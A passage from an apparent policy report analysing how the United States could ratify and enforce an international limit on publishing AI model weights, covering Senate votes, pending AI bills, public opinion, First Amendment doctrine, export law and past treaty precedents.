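Negotiators could try to write a self-executing treaty, which courts could apply directly, and the Senate could consent to it on that understanding. In recent decades, however, the Senate has often attached declarations that a treaty is not self-executing. Lawyers also usually hold that a treaty cannot by itself create a crime or spend public money, and a release limit would need both penalties and paid testers. On that view, Congress would also have to pass a statute, which could conflict with the First Amendment because publishing weights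 may be protected speech.

### How a later president could leave

The Senate has little say over how a treaty ends. President Carter gave notice in 1978 that he was ending the defence treaty with Taiwan, and the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge from Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress without deciding whether Carter had needed congressional consent. Later presidents assumed they had the same power. George W. Bush left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and Trump left the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019.

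In December 2023, Congress barred the president from withdrawing from NATO without the approval of two thirds of the Senate or a new act of Congress. It could attach a similar clause to an AI agreement, though no court has ruled on whether such a clause is constitutional.

Executive agreements have been less stable. Barack Obama joined the Paris climate agreement in 2016 without a Senate vote. Trump left it, Joe Biden rejoined on his first day in office, and Trump ordered a second withdrawal on the first day of his second term. Political commitments are even easier to abandon. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was one, and Trump withdrew from it in 2018 without having to give notice.

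A domestic statute would make a release limit harder to undo, because withdrawing from an agreement does not repeal the law that implements it. If a president left the agreement, American companies would still be unable to publish covered models until Congress changed the law. That would also reassure other governments. However, Congress might not want to keep American developers under a limit that China no longer had to observe. As a compromise, the statute could let the domestic ban lapse if the agreement ended or another party openly broke it.

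### The count in the Senate

If *n* senators attend, the number of votes a treaty needs is:

votes needed = 2*n*/3, rounded up

With all 100 present that is 67, and with 97 present it is 65.

In November 2026 the Democrats gained four Senate seats, enough for a majority of at least 51 to 49, including independents who sit with them, according to Scripps News' *Democrats win control of U.S. Senate, reclaiming majority from Republicans* (2026). If the split is 51 to 49 from January 2027, a treaty will need 67 votes when every senator is present, so a Republican president would need all 49 Republicans and 18 Democrats, and a Democratic president would need all 51 Democrats and 16 Republicans. Voters will fill about a third of the seats in 2028, so the next president will face a somewhat different Senate, but neither party has held 67 seats since the 1960s.

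An ordinary act of Congress needs only a majority in each house, but ending debate on a bill in the Senate usually takes 60 votes. A Republican president would therefore need the votes of 11 Democratic senators, and a Democratic president would need those of 9 Republicans. In either case, that is seven fewer than for a treaty, but the president would also need a majority in the House of Representatives.

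These figures assume that the president's party is united, which is doubtful for a treaty with China. Even treaties with wide support have failed in the Senate. A Republican president who asked for a release limit might well find 18 Democrats to support it, since Democrats have been readier to regulate AI, but could lose many Republicans. A Democratic president would have more trouble winning Republican votes than keeping Democratic ones.

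### Bills on advanced AI

By early December 2026, Congress had passed none of the main bills on advanced AI. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not become law by then.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act deals most directly with international agreements. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, announced it on 3 September. The bill would permanently ban superintelligent AI, pause advanced development until a new federal regulator writes safety rules, and direct the United States to seek agreements that prevent superintelligence everywhere, according to a press release from Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The release called the bill "forthcoming", but the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban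 artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported the same day that Sanders had introduced it. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* compared the bill's penalties to those for illegally developing nuclear weapons.

Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence to include any system that "can easily be modified" to match human performance across a broad range of tasks. This would matter to open developers because they would have to consider what other people might turn their models into, as testers would in the worst-case testing that a release treaty needs. But the bill goes far beyond a limit on publication, since it would forbid developing such a system at all. Its instruction to negotiate would also be hard to enforce. Congress can tell a president to pursue an agreement, but presidents regard diplomacy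 as their responsibility, and a reluctant one could hold a few meetings and report no progress.

Three other bills deal more closely with the release of models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) finds that all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations, and give the government power to block dangerous models.

- **The MONITOR Act.** Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced it around the start of December. Developers of advanced models would need approval before release, and independent organisations would do the testing.
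- **The SAFE AI Act.** Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, have published a discussion draft. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. The Commerce Secretary could block an unacceptably dangerous release.
- **The revised FRONTIER Act.** Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is its sponsor. It is the least prescriptive of the three and contains no binding federal safety standards.

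Maloy's support makes the SAFE AI Act the only bipartisan bill of the three. The sponsors had already published its main ideas on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). The Act would also let the government limit how fast a company's models gain new abilities. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once. For weight release, the emergency power is more important than the other measures, because developers could publish models before those took effect.

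In their comparison, Hashim and colleagues mention no duty to negotiate with other countries and no separate rule for open weights. Publishing a model's weights is a form of release, so a law that required approval before release would presumably cover it unless Congress wrote an exemption. The MONITOR Act could therefore give the United States most of the domestic law a treaty would need, without mentioning treaties. Its sponsors would have to make sure it also covered people who modify or repost a model, because a system designed for large developers could easily miss them.

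Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, both Republicans, proposed an earlier FRONTIER Act in July as H.R. 9925, with Trahan as one of five original cosponsors. Its duties, which included independent audits and incident reports, depended on the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Basing duties on size spares start-ups but works poorly for weight release, because a small company's published model can do as much harm as a large one's. Obernolte has not formally joined Trahan's revised version, though Hashim and colleagues report that the two are still talking.

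Members of Congress have also responded to calls for international action with purely domestic measures. In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. Rep. Whitesides's office presents the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act as a direct response to that request. The bill would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation track how well AI systems can develop their successors. This tracking might eventually help negotiators, but it is much less than the employees asked for.

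Sanders has also tried economic pressure. In March 2026 he introduced S. 4214, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which would halt construction of new data centres until Congress passed AI safeguards. It would also restrict exports of advanced chips to countries without comparable laws. The Senate referred the bill to the Commerce Committee.

### Bills that would limit regulation

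Several proposals would restrict AI regulation, mostly state regulation. In 2025 supporters of the industry tried to use a budget bill to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. LawAI, a legal research institute, has described the plan as replacing state AI laws with essentially nothing.

The Great American AI Act, a draft that Obernolte and Trahan published in June 2026, would have paired federal rules for the most advanced models with a three-year block on some state laws. Critics quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) objected that it turned a minimum standard into a maximum. The draft also had a section on international cooperation, which one supporter described as work with "like-minded partners", according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The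 Action Plan uses the same phrase, which does not obviously include China. The July FRONTIER Act kept the draft's main federal duties and narrowed its restrictions on states, as *Congress moves at tech pace* explains.

Senators were discussing a similar exchange in September. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), their draft would have given AI companies a legal duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, but also overridden state AI laws. The SANDBOX Act, which Republican Senator Ted Cruz proposed in September 2025, would instead let AI companies apply for exemptions from federal regulations for up to ten years in total.

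Overriding state laws need not conflict with a treaty, and a single national rule would be easier for other governments to check. But if Congress overrides the states without giving any federal agency power over releases, no American authority could enforce a limit. Hashim and colleagues point out that none of the three main bills now overrides stronger state laws, which is a good sign for supporters of a treaty.

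Bipartisan interest has not yet produced much legislation. In September, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). House committees approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

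### Public opinion

Most Americans want AI to develop more slowly. In five national polls in 2026, between 55 and 77 percent of adults said it was moving too fast or should slow down (Hendrix 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*). The range is wide partly because each pollster worded the question differently.

In September, the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC asked US adults whether AI was developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right speed. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that 64 percent chose "too fast" and 8 percent "too slow". About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly under half said the same of competing with China, which is Trump's main argument against limits.

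Republican voters also seem less committed to the administration's position than its officials are. An online poll, *Trump and AI* (2026), asked 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September, "Which do you prioritize most when it comes to AI?" Seventy-six percent chose safety and 12 percent chose innovation, with a margin of error of four points. Among Republicans, 73 percent chose safety. Forty percent of Republicans approved of Trump's handling of AI policy, and 42 percent were unsure.

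None of these questions concerns an agreement with other countries. Someone who wants AI to slow down may still distrust China, or want American companies to face only American rules. The closest is a September poll reported in Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026). The bill includes a search for international agreements, but respondents could easily have backed it for the pause alone. Support for a treaty on model weights is even harder to infer, because a voter who fears large technology companies might like free models.

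Senators also have to consider how much voters care. After the November elections, the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan said that AI was the main influence on one percent of votes, the lowest of any issue on his list (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). In the same elections, opponents of data centres won 40 of 41 local ballot contests. Those results show that people will vote against data centres planned near their homes, but they are little evidence of whether voters would reward a senator for ratifying a treaty.

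### Likely candidates in 2028

Possible presidential candidates have talked mostly about domestic AI policy. Among the Republicans, Vance's views are the best documented. When heads of AI companies asked for government oversight in September, he said it felt like a "Trojan horse" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Where the candidates stand on AI*). He still argues, as he did in Paris, that heavy regulation could help both China and the largest American companies. A limit on releasing model weights would be difficult for him to support because it would restrict the smaller companies he wants to protect.

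Other Republicans might differ. Marco Rubio runs the State Department, which organised Pax Silica, so he has some experience of coordinated limits on technology, although only against rivals. Ron DeSantis, the governor of Florida, has supported state AI rules and opposed federal attempts to override them, but that position concerns who regulates AI within the United States, and he could hold it while rejecting any foreign commitment.

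Public anxiety about AI is becoming a rallying cry for Democrats, according to *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* (Mills and Curi, 2026). *Newsom's big AI swings put 2028 in focus* (Curi, 2026) reports that Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, issued an executive order on AI in September while Congress was deadlocked. He has been more cautious about regulating open models. Many open-source developers opposed SB 1047, a state bill on the safety of the largest models, and he vetoed it in 2024. A year later he signed a milder law that relied mainly on disclosure.

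Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez joined Sanders in proposing the data-centre moratorium. Kamala Harris has the most direct experience of international AI talks. She represented the United States at the 2023 Bletchley summit, which produced only a political commitment. A Democratic victory in 2028 would probably make the White House friendlier to AI regulation, but the new president might not be willing to use political capital to win 16 Republican votes for a treaty.

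### The most realistic route

The most realistic route to an agreement limiting what private companies publish is an ordinary statute, followed by an executive agreement that the statute authorises. Congress would give an agency power to test models and block the publication of those above a threshold. The statute would also let the president make agreements with governments that imposed an equivalent limit, and it could delay the American ban until China's took effect.

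The main argument for this route is that it requires one legislative fight instead of two. Even after winning 67 votes in the Senate for a treaty, the president would normally still have to ask both houses for a law that applied the limit to companies. If Congress passed that law first, the agreement would bind the country without a separate two-thirds vote. American negotiators could also show other governments that they were able to keep their promise, which Bush could not do in *Medellín*.

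Some senators would object that an agreement this important should come to them as a treaty. Their argument would be stronger if the agreement also restricted the armed forces, because a 1961 arms control law allows the president to accept militarily significant limits on American forces or weapons only through a treaty or an act of Congress. A limit on publishing model weights would not restrict which models the Pentagon could use, and an act of Congress would satisfy the 1961 law even if it did.

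An executive agreement on the president's sole authority would be quicker but would give the government no new power over companies. The same is true of a political commitment, such as parallel promises by Washington and Beijing to discourage dangerous releases. Such a commitment could still be a useful first step if the leading developers cooperated, as they did with the voluntary White House Accord, but it would depend on the goodwill of every company able to train a model dangerous to release, including those whose business is publishing weights.

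A Democratic Congress could start writing the statute in January 2027, but Trump will be president until January 2029 and could veto it. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of those voting in each house. With full attendance, that means 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, the same number of Senate votes a treaty would need.

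## Whether US law would allow a limit on publishing weights

Even if Congress passed the necessary statute, a company that wanted to publish a model could argue in court that the ban violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The government could not defend the ban just by saying that a treaty required it. After Clarice Covert killed her husband, a US Air Force sergeant, at a base in England, a US military court convicted her without a jury, as an agreement with Britain allowed. In *Reid v. Covert* (1957), the Supreme Court ruled that she had a right to a civilian trial. Four justices wrote that no agreement with another country could free the government from the Constitution's limits.

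A majority adopted that rule in *Boos v. Barry* (1988), when the Court struck down a ban in Washington on displaying signs near an embassy if they brought its government into disrepute. The United States had promised by treaty to protect the dignity of embassies, but the Court held that an international obligation did not automatically justify restricting speech.

A treaty could still help the government indirectly, because judges ask whether a restriction on speech would reduce the harm. If Chinese companies were free to publish equally capable models, an American developer could fairly argue that a US ban achieved little. A treaty that bound China would remove much of that objection.

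### The argument that weights are speech

The argument for protection extends earlier rulings about software:

1. The First Amendment protects technical information, even in a notation that only experts can read.
2. Source code, the text that programmers write, can qualify, because programmers use it to explain ideas to each other.
3. Weights are also technical information that researchers study, and they reflect the developer's choices about what a model should say.
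4. The government may forbid the publication of protected speech only if it passes a demanding test.
5. A ban on publishing weights must therefore pass that test.

The rulings on source code came from disputes over encryption in the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper about it, and the State Department refused permission for both. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for him, reasoning that cryptographers use source code much as mathematicians use equations. The panel expressly did not decide whether the same was true of object code, the ones and zeros a computer runs. The court then withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the case ended before that panel could rule.

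*Bernstein* is therefore not binding precedent, although other judges often cite it. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, but said that judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it. That decision binds the federal courts in four states, including Ohio and Michigan.

Recent writers have tried to extend this protection to AI. In *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, Barthold (2026) argues that Americans have a right to receive a model's answers, and that a company exercises editorial judgement when it chooses training data and guardrails. In *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make*, Özden (2026) compares models that Anthropic trains on a written statement of values with the custom wedding websites that the Supreme Court treated as "pure speech"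 in *303 Creative* (2023). An essay in Lawfare goes further and claims that language models are themselves a form of pure speech, but concedes that this is contestable.

These arguments support protecting a model's output more strongly than they support protecting the publication of its weights. A company barred from publishing a model's weights could still sell access to the model, with the same values and the same answers, so the ban would not stop the company from conveying its message. The argument from users' rights is stronger for those who cannot use a hosted model, such as a clinic that is not allowed to send patient records to an outside company.

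### The argument that weights are functional

Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that the source-code cases do not cover weights because weights resemble object code more than source code. A programmer can read a short program and see what its writer meant, but nobody can do that with a model's billions of numbers, which people distribute mainly so that computers can run them.

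Rozenshtein also quotes the law professor Orin Kerr's objection to *Junger*. Kerr argues that a new kind of padlock isn't speech just because handing it to someone is an excellent way to explain how it works. Otherwise almost any object would be speech, because every object conveys information about itself.

In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) reach the same conclusion about weights but think the First Amendment probably does protect training algorithms, which engineers write, read and discuss. Scher also worked on MIRI's draft agreement, which would ban some AI research as well as large training runs. By his own analysis, the research bans would face a much harder constitutional test than a limit on publishing weights.

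The functional view faces some good objections. Researchers study weights to learn how models work, and people sometimes remove safeguards by finding a pattern in the model and editing it. Weights might also count as scientific data, which can be protected as speech even when nobody could read it unaided. Rozenshtein replies that weights are still mainly used to make a machine do something. He accepts two exceptions. A ban might violate users' rights if it stopped them from using a model at all, and someone might publish weights as a protest against AI regulation. Even then, he thinks the government could win if it had an important reason unrelated to suppressing speech and restricted no more speech than necessary.

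Lawyers call that test intermediate scrutiny. Strict scrutiny is harder to satisfy, because the government needs a compelling reason and must usually show that no less restrictive measure would work. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, an essay about California's SB 1047, predicts that judges would apply intermediate scrutiny to a safety rule about what weights do. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), for example, the Second Circuit accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was partly speech but still upheld an order against distributing it.

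The functional view is more persuasive for weights, but it fits some dangers better than others. A model that breaks into a network unaided is working as a tool, while one that teaches a novice to make a pathogen is dangerous because of what its answers communicate. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court applied a more demanding test than intermediate scrutiny to a ban on giving expert advice to terrorist groups, because whether the speakers broke the law depended on what they said, though the government still won. A threshold for biological weapons might therefore face a harder test than one for hacking, although the damage from a biological attack is harder to repair.

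### What the courts had decided by late 2026

No court has decided whether weights are speech, and Vagle (2026) still called the question unclear at the end of October in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*. The closest recent ruling concerns a New Jersey law making it a crime to give the computer files for 3D-printing a firearm to anyone who is not a licensed manufacturer. Defense Distributed, a company that publishes such files, challenged the law.

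A First Amendment claim over computer files for ghost guns failed in February 2026 in the Third Circuit's *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*. The judges accepted that the First Amendment can protect code, but Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) reports that they found too few facts in the complaint to show that these files were expressive. Under that approach, an AI developer would have to explain what its weights express, and to whom. A developer who could choose where to sue would have a better chance in Ohio than in New Jersey.

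In August, Defense Distributed (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether "communicative computer code" is protected without further evidence that it is expressive. Even a ruling in its favour might not help AI developers much, because they would still have to show that weights communicate something to people.

Other AI cases are about what companies must disclose. xAI is challenging a California law that requires developers to describe their training data. In *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built*, the Knight First Amendment Institute urged the Ninth Circuit to uphold a lower court's refusal to block the law. A ruling could affect how much a government may make developers reveal about a model, but not whether it may stop them from publishing one.

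Lawyers also disagree about the government's chances. Mark and Scher think judges would probably let the government require approval before release. But Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

### Prior restraint and the hydrogen bomb article

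If weights are even partly speech, requiring a licence to publish them would also raise the problem of prior restraint. A prior restraint is an order or rule that forbids publication in advance instead of punishing the publisher afterwards, and American judges presume that it is unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say disclosure would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage to the country or its people. Mark and Scher treat that standard as the test for the strictest kind of prior restraint.

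The government came closest to meeting it in *United States v. Progressive* (1979). Howard Morland had written an article for *The Progressive*, a monthly magazine, on how a hydrogen bomb works. He had pieced the design together from public sources and interviews, without access to secret files. The government relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts information about nuclear weapon design even if a private citizen worked it out, and lets officials ask a court to stop its disclosure.

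Judge Robert Warren reasoned that wrongly stopping the article would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, but wrongly allowing it might help another country build a hydrogen bomb, which no court could reverse. He forbade publication. That September, while an appeal was pending, a newspaper in Madison printed a letter containing much of the same information. The government dropped the case and the magazine published the article. No higher court ruled on Warren's reasoning, so the case is a weak precedent.

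A licence requirement for publishing weights would rest on the same concern about irreversible harm. It could also fail in the same way, because one leak or one foreign release could leave the government with nothing to protect. Officials might persuade a judge to delay the release of a new model, but they would struggle to defend a ban on reposting, which would punish people for sharing a file that thousands already had.

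In other ways the government would have a better case than it had in 1979. Morland's article explained a design to human readers, who would have needed plutonium and an advanced weapons industry to build it. Someone who downloads a model with strong hacking ability needs only computers to run it. Another difference is that the government objected to the ideas in Morland's article, whereas a licence based on test results would leave a developer free to publish papers about how the model works.

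The procedure would also be different. Warren issued an order against one magazine after hearing evidence about one article, while a licensing law would make every developer ask permission before any judge was involved. Mark and Scher call this an administrative prior restraint, which judges may accept if the procedure protects applicants well enough.

### Published technology in export law

Existing export law does little to stop publication. Commerce Department regulations control the transfer of sensitive software and technology to foreigners, but generally exclude anything "published", meaning available to the public without restrictions on further distribution. Posting a file on an open website counts as publishing it. A company could therefore need a licence to send weights privately to one customer abroad, but not to post them publicly. The withdrawn 2025 export rule expressly kept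 this exclusion for weights.

The exclusion is partly a policy choice. Since the disputes of the 1990s, the department has kept some encryption software under control even after publication, so it could try to write a similar rule for weights. But in recent years the Supreme Court has required agencies to show clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance, and a ban on publishing the leading open models might well count as such a decision.

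Other governments would have to make a similar change, because members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of mostly Western countries that coordinates export controls, also exempt technology in the public domain. China is not a member. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, how such international standards apply to AI models is open to interpretation.

Officials have the most control before publication, when they can restrict the transfer of weights to a foreign customer, a data centre abroad or a foreign employee in the United States. Once the weights are public, as Khawam argues, officials have to rely on chokepoints, the most obvious being chips.

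Officials may also be able to control access to models that companies keep on their own servers, but the law is unsettled. The June 2026 letter to Anthropic covered foreigners who only sent prompts and received answers, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* asks whether a company exports anything in that case. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) calls the legal authority plausible. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that Congress had never given the department this power. Because the department has since lifted the controls, the court may never decide the question.

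None of these controls would stop an American company from uploading its own model for anyone to download. A treaty would require the United States to control such uploads, and export law is a poor basis for doing so. A licence for speech usually needs certain protections to be lawful, including ordinary judicial review, but the statute behind the regulations exempts most of the department's decisions from that review.

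### Safeguards for a licence

Vagle argues that the government should build First Amendment protections into any licensing requirement for weights, even though courts may decide that weights are not speech. This is sensible, because the protections could keep courts from striking down the requirement if they decide that weights are speech. They would also reassure other parties to a treaty that an American judge was unlikely to overturn the US limit.

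The Supreme Court worked out most of these protections in cases about films, parades and newspaper stands. The law must give officials clear standards, so that they cannot refuse a licence because they dislike the applicant. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Court held that officials must quickly either grant the licence or go to court, where a judge must decide promptly and the censor must prove that the film is unprotected.

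The Court has been more lenient about permits that do not depend on what someone wants to say. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), it upheld a permit system for large events in public parks without requiring the full *Freedman* procedure. The city still needed adequate standards, and applicants could challenge a refusal in court. A government that wanted to license weights would argue that it was regulating hacking ability, not ideas, and so needed to meet only the *Thomas* requirements, but it should not count on winning that argument.

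The Trump administration's unpublished testing framework would have trouble meeting even those. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls it a de facto licensing system. But it exempts open-weight models, so nobody is likely to challenge it in court over a refusal to allow publication.

### A hypothetical 60-day licence

Consider a hypothetical American statute, which no member of Congress has proposed:

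*Nobody may publish the weights of a model that completes more than half the tasks in the government's hacking test without a licence. The agency must decide each application within 60 days.*

The score makes it fairly clear who needs a licence. Testers should try to make each model more dangerous before scoring it, but that would make it less clear who needs one, because the score would then depend on the testers' skill and effort. The agency could publish its methods and some sample tasks, and let a judge examine the rest in private.

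However, the statute does not specify when the agency may refuse a licence. An official could approve a model from a large company and reject an equally capable one from a critic of the president. This is the rule's most serious defect, but Congress could easily correct it by requiring the agency to grant a licence unless it showed that publication would help attackers substantially more than publicly available models already do.

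Sixty days may also be too long. In *Teitel Film Corp. v. Cusack* (1968), the Supreme Court struck down a Chicago film ordinance under which officials could take 50 to 57 days before going to court. The park permits in *Thomas* took at most 28 days. A judge might allow more time for testing a model for dangerous abilities, since that takes longer than reviewing a film. But the quick British and American test of Kimi K3 suggests that a preliminary assessment need not take two months. A 30-day limit, matching the maximum early-access period in Trump's June order, would be easier to defend.

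The rule also needs a remedy for delay. If a developer applied on 1 March, the agency would have until 30 April to answer, but the statute provides no remedy if the agency missed that deadline. Automatic approval would protect the developer but risk an irreversible release, while automatic refusal would let the agency ban a model by doing nothing. Congress could instead require the agency to go to court before the deadline, prove its case, and obtain a temporary order if the judge needed more time.

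Finally, a judge would consider how much the rule restricted. It would leave companies free to train models, sell access to them and publish research, which counts in its favour. Congress could make it easier to defend by letting vetted researchers study restricted weights in secure facilities. The rule would be harder to defend if the government set the score so low that most good programming models needed a licence. The Lawfare essay on SB 1047 gives two other examples of how a rule might fail: officials could reject developers' safety evidence without reading it, or set a standard they knew nobody could meet.

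With these changes the rule would have a reasonable chance of surviving, at least for models that can carry out attacks themselves. But under real judicial review the government would sometimes lose, and a judge might then allow an American company to publish a model that the treaty prohibited. The United States would then breach an obligation it could not lawfully enforce, much as it did after *Medellín*. Its negotiators would therefore need a clause that excused a party when its constitution prevented it from stopping a release. China might well object, since its courts would be very unlikely to create a similar exception for Chinese companies.

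## Conditions for joining, drawn from past US treaty decisions

When the Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, it added a clause of that kind, under which nothing in the convention required action the Constitution prohibits, "as interpreted by the United States". The United States joined the next day. The best evidence of what else the United States would want before it accepted a limit on weight release comes from seven treaty decisions between 1988 and 2010, four of them acceptances and three refusals.

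### Limits the United States accepted

Ronald Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987. It abolished a class of ground-launched missiles. The Soviet Union had to destroy 1,752 of them and the United States 867, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Ratifies INF; Dole and Byrd to Fly to Moscow*. Each side could inspect the other's sites, according to the newspaper's *Senate Panel Approves INF Treaty, 17-2*. Voteview's *100th Congress > Senate > Vote 586* records the Senate's final vote, on 27 May 1988, as 93 to 5. The only major change senators made was to bar later administrations from reinterpreting the treaty.

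The Montreal Protocol is a closer precedent because it restricted private companies. It limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were used in refrigerators and plastic foams and were destroying the ozone layer. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024) describes how Reagan's cabinet split over the treaty. The State Department and the Environmental Protection Agency wanted to halve the use of CFCs, while Interior Secretary Donald Hodel and several other departments resisted. In May 1987 the president's economic advisers, who had begun as sceptics, calculated that a freeze followed by a 20 percent cut would prevent about 992,900 American deaths, with benefits about 100 times the costs. They thought a further 30 percent cut, which would save another 78,700 lives, was also justified. Reagan overruled Hodel's group in June.

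The State Department also argued that if the talks failed, the courts would probably force the EPA to restrict American producers alone. The country had already banned CFCs in aerosol sprays in 1978, and a treaty would make foreign competitors bear the same costs. Reagan (1987) told the Senate that the United States had taken a leading role in the negotiations, which the UN Environment Programme hosted. The Los Angeles Times' *Senate Ratifies Pact on Ozone* reports that the Senate approved the protocol 83 to 0 after two minutes of debate.

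Two provisions protected American companies from bearing the burden alone. The president explained in April 1988 that the protocol would take effect only if at least 11 countries, accounting for two thirds of world consumption, ratified it (Reagan Library, 1988). Melvyn Levitsky noted in a State Department memorandum that the protocol also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out.

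The Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons and lets international inspectors visit chemical plants, was more contentious. The Senate approved it by 74 votes to 26 on 24 April 1997, with 28 conditions. Clinton (1997), in *Message to the Senate on the Chemical Weapons Convention*, described them as covering "virtually every issue of interest and concern". The resolution (U.S. Senate, 1997) requires the president to certify every year that the limits on the most dangerous chemicals are not significantly harming American companies, and to send any amendment to the Senate. The president also had to certify that the convention did not oblige the United States to weaken its export controls.

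Other conditions dealt with inspections. According to the Arms Control Association's *Summary of the Senate Resolution of Ratification*, samples that inspectors collect in the United States may not go to foreign laboratories, and inspectors need a search warrant if a plant's owner refuses them entry. Senators could easily demand similar conditions in a treaty on weight release. They might insist that testers examine American models only in American facilities, that chip controls stay in place, and that the Senate vote on any change to the capability threshold.

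New START, which Barack Obama signed with Russia in April 2010, limited each side to 1,550 strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. US military leaders and nearly every former Republican secretary of state and defence supported it, according to Brookings' *Senate Ratifies New START*, but only 13 Republican senators voted for it. The Senate approved the treaty by 71 votes to 26 on 22 December. The Washington Times (2010) called 71 the lowest number of "yes" votes for any ratified arms-control pact of its kind.

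The conditions in the Congressional Record's *Treaty with Russia on Measures for Further Reduction* (2010) indicate what it took to win even that many votes. The president had to certify that the United States could monitor Russian compliance effectively and would have timely warning if Russia prepared to exceed the limits. He also had to certify that he intended to modernise or replace America's nuclear missiles, submarines and bombers, and that the United States would keep developing missile defences.

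### Limits the United States refused

On 25 July 1997, before governments met in Kyoto to negotiate limits on greenhouse gases, the Senate voted 95 to 0 (Competitive Enterprise Institute, 1997) to adopt a resolution by Robert Byrd, a Democrat, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican. The resolution, *S. Res. 98* (U.S. Senate, 1997), advised the president not to sign any agreement that limited rich countries' emissions unless developing countries took on scheduled limits "within the same compliance period". It named China among the countries that the negotiations would exempt. It also opposed any agreement that would seriously harm the US economy. Although the resolution had no legal force, the Clinton administration never sent the Kyoto Protocol to the Senate after signing it in 1998.

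The Senate rejected the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty on 13 October 1999, with 48 votes in favour, 51 against and Senator Byrd voting "present" (Congressional Record, *Closing Remarks of Debate and Roll Call Vote*, 1999). It was the first security treaty the Senate had defeated since the Treaty of Versailles, according to the Arms Control Association's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty; Clinton Vows to Continue Moratorium*. Senator Jon Kyl, a Republican, called the test ban treaty unverifiable and unenforceable.

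Yet the United States had conducted no nuclear tests since 1992, and many of the treaty's opponents wanted to continue the moratorium, according to their statements in International Information Programs' *Republicans Want Moratorium on Nuclear Testing* (1999), a State Department publication. They supported not testing as a policy but refused to make it an obligation. American AI companies that keep their best weights private, and officials who approve, could take the same view of a treaty limiting the release of weights.

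George W. Bush's administration rejected the third agreement, a protocol that would have added declarations and site visits to the Biological Weapons Convention. Ambassador Donald Mahley announced the decision in Geneva on 25 July 2001, after six and a half years of talks. He said the protocol would not improve anyone's ability to verify compliance and would put business secrets and biodefence work at risk (International Information Programs, *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*, 2001).

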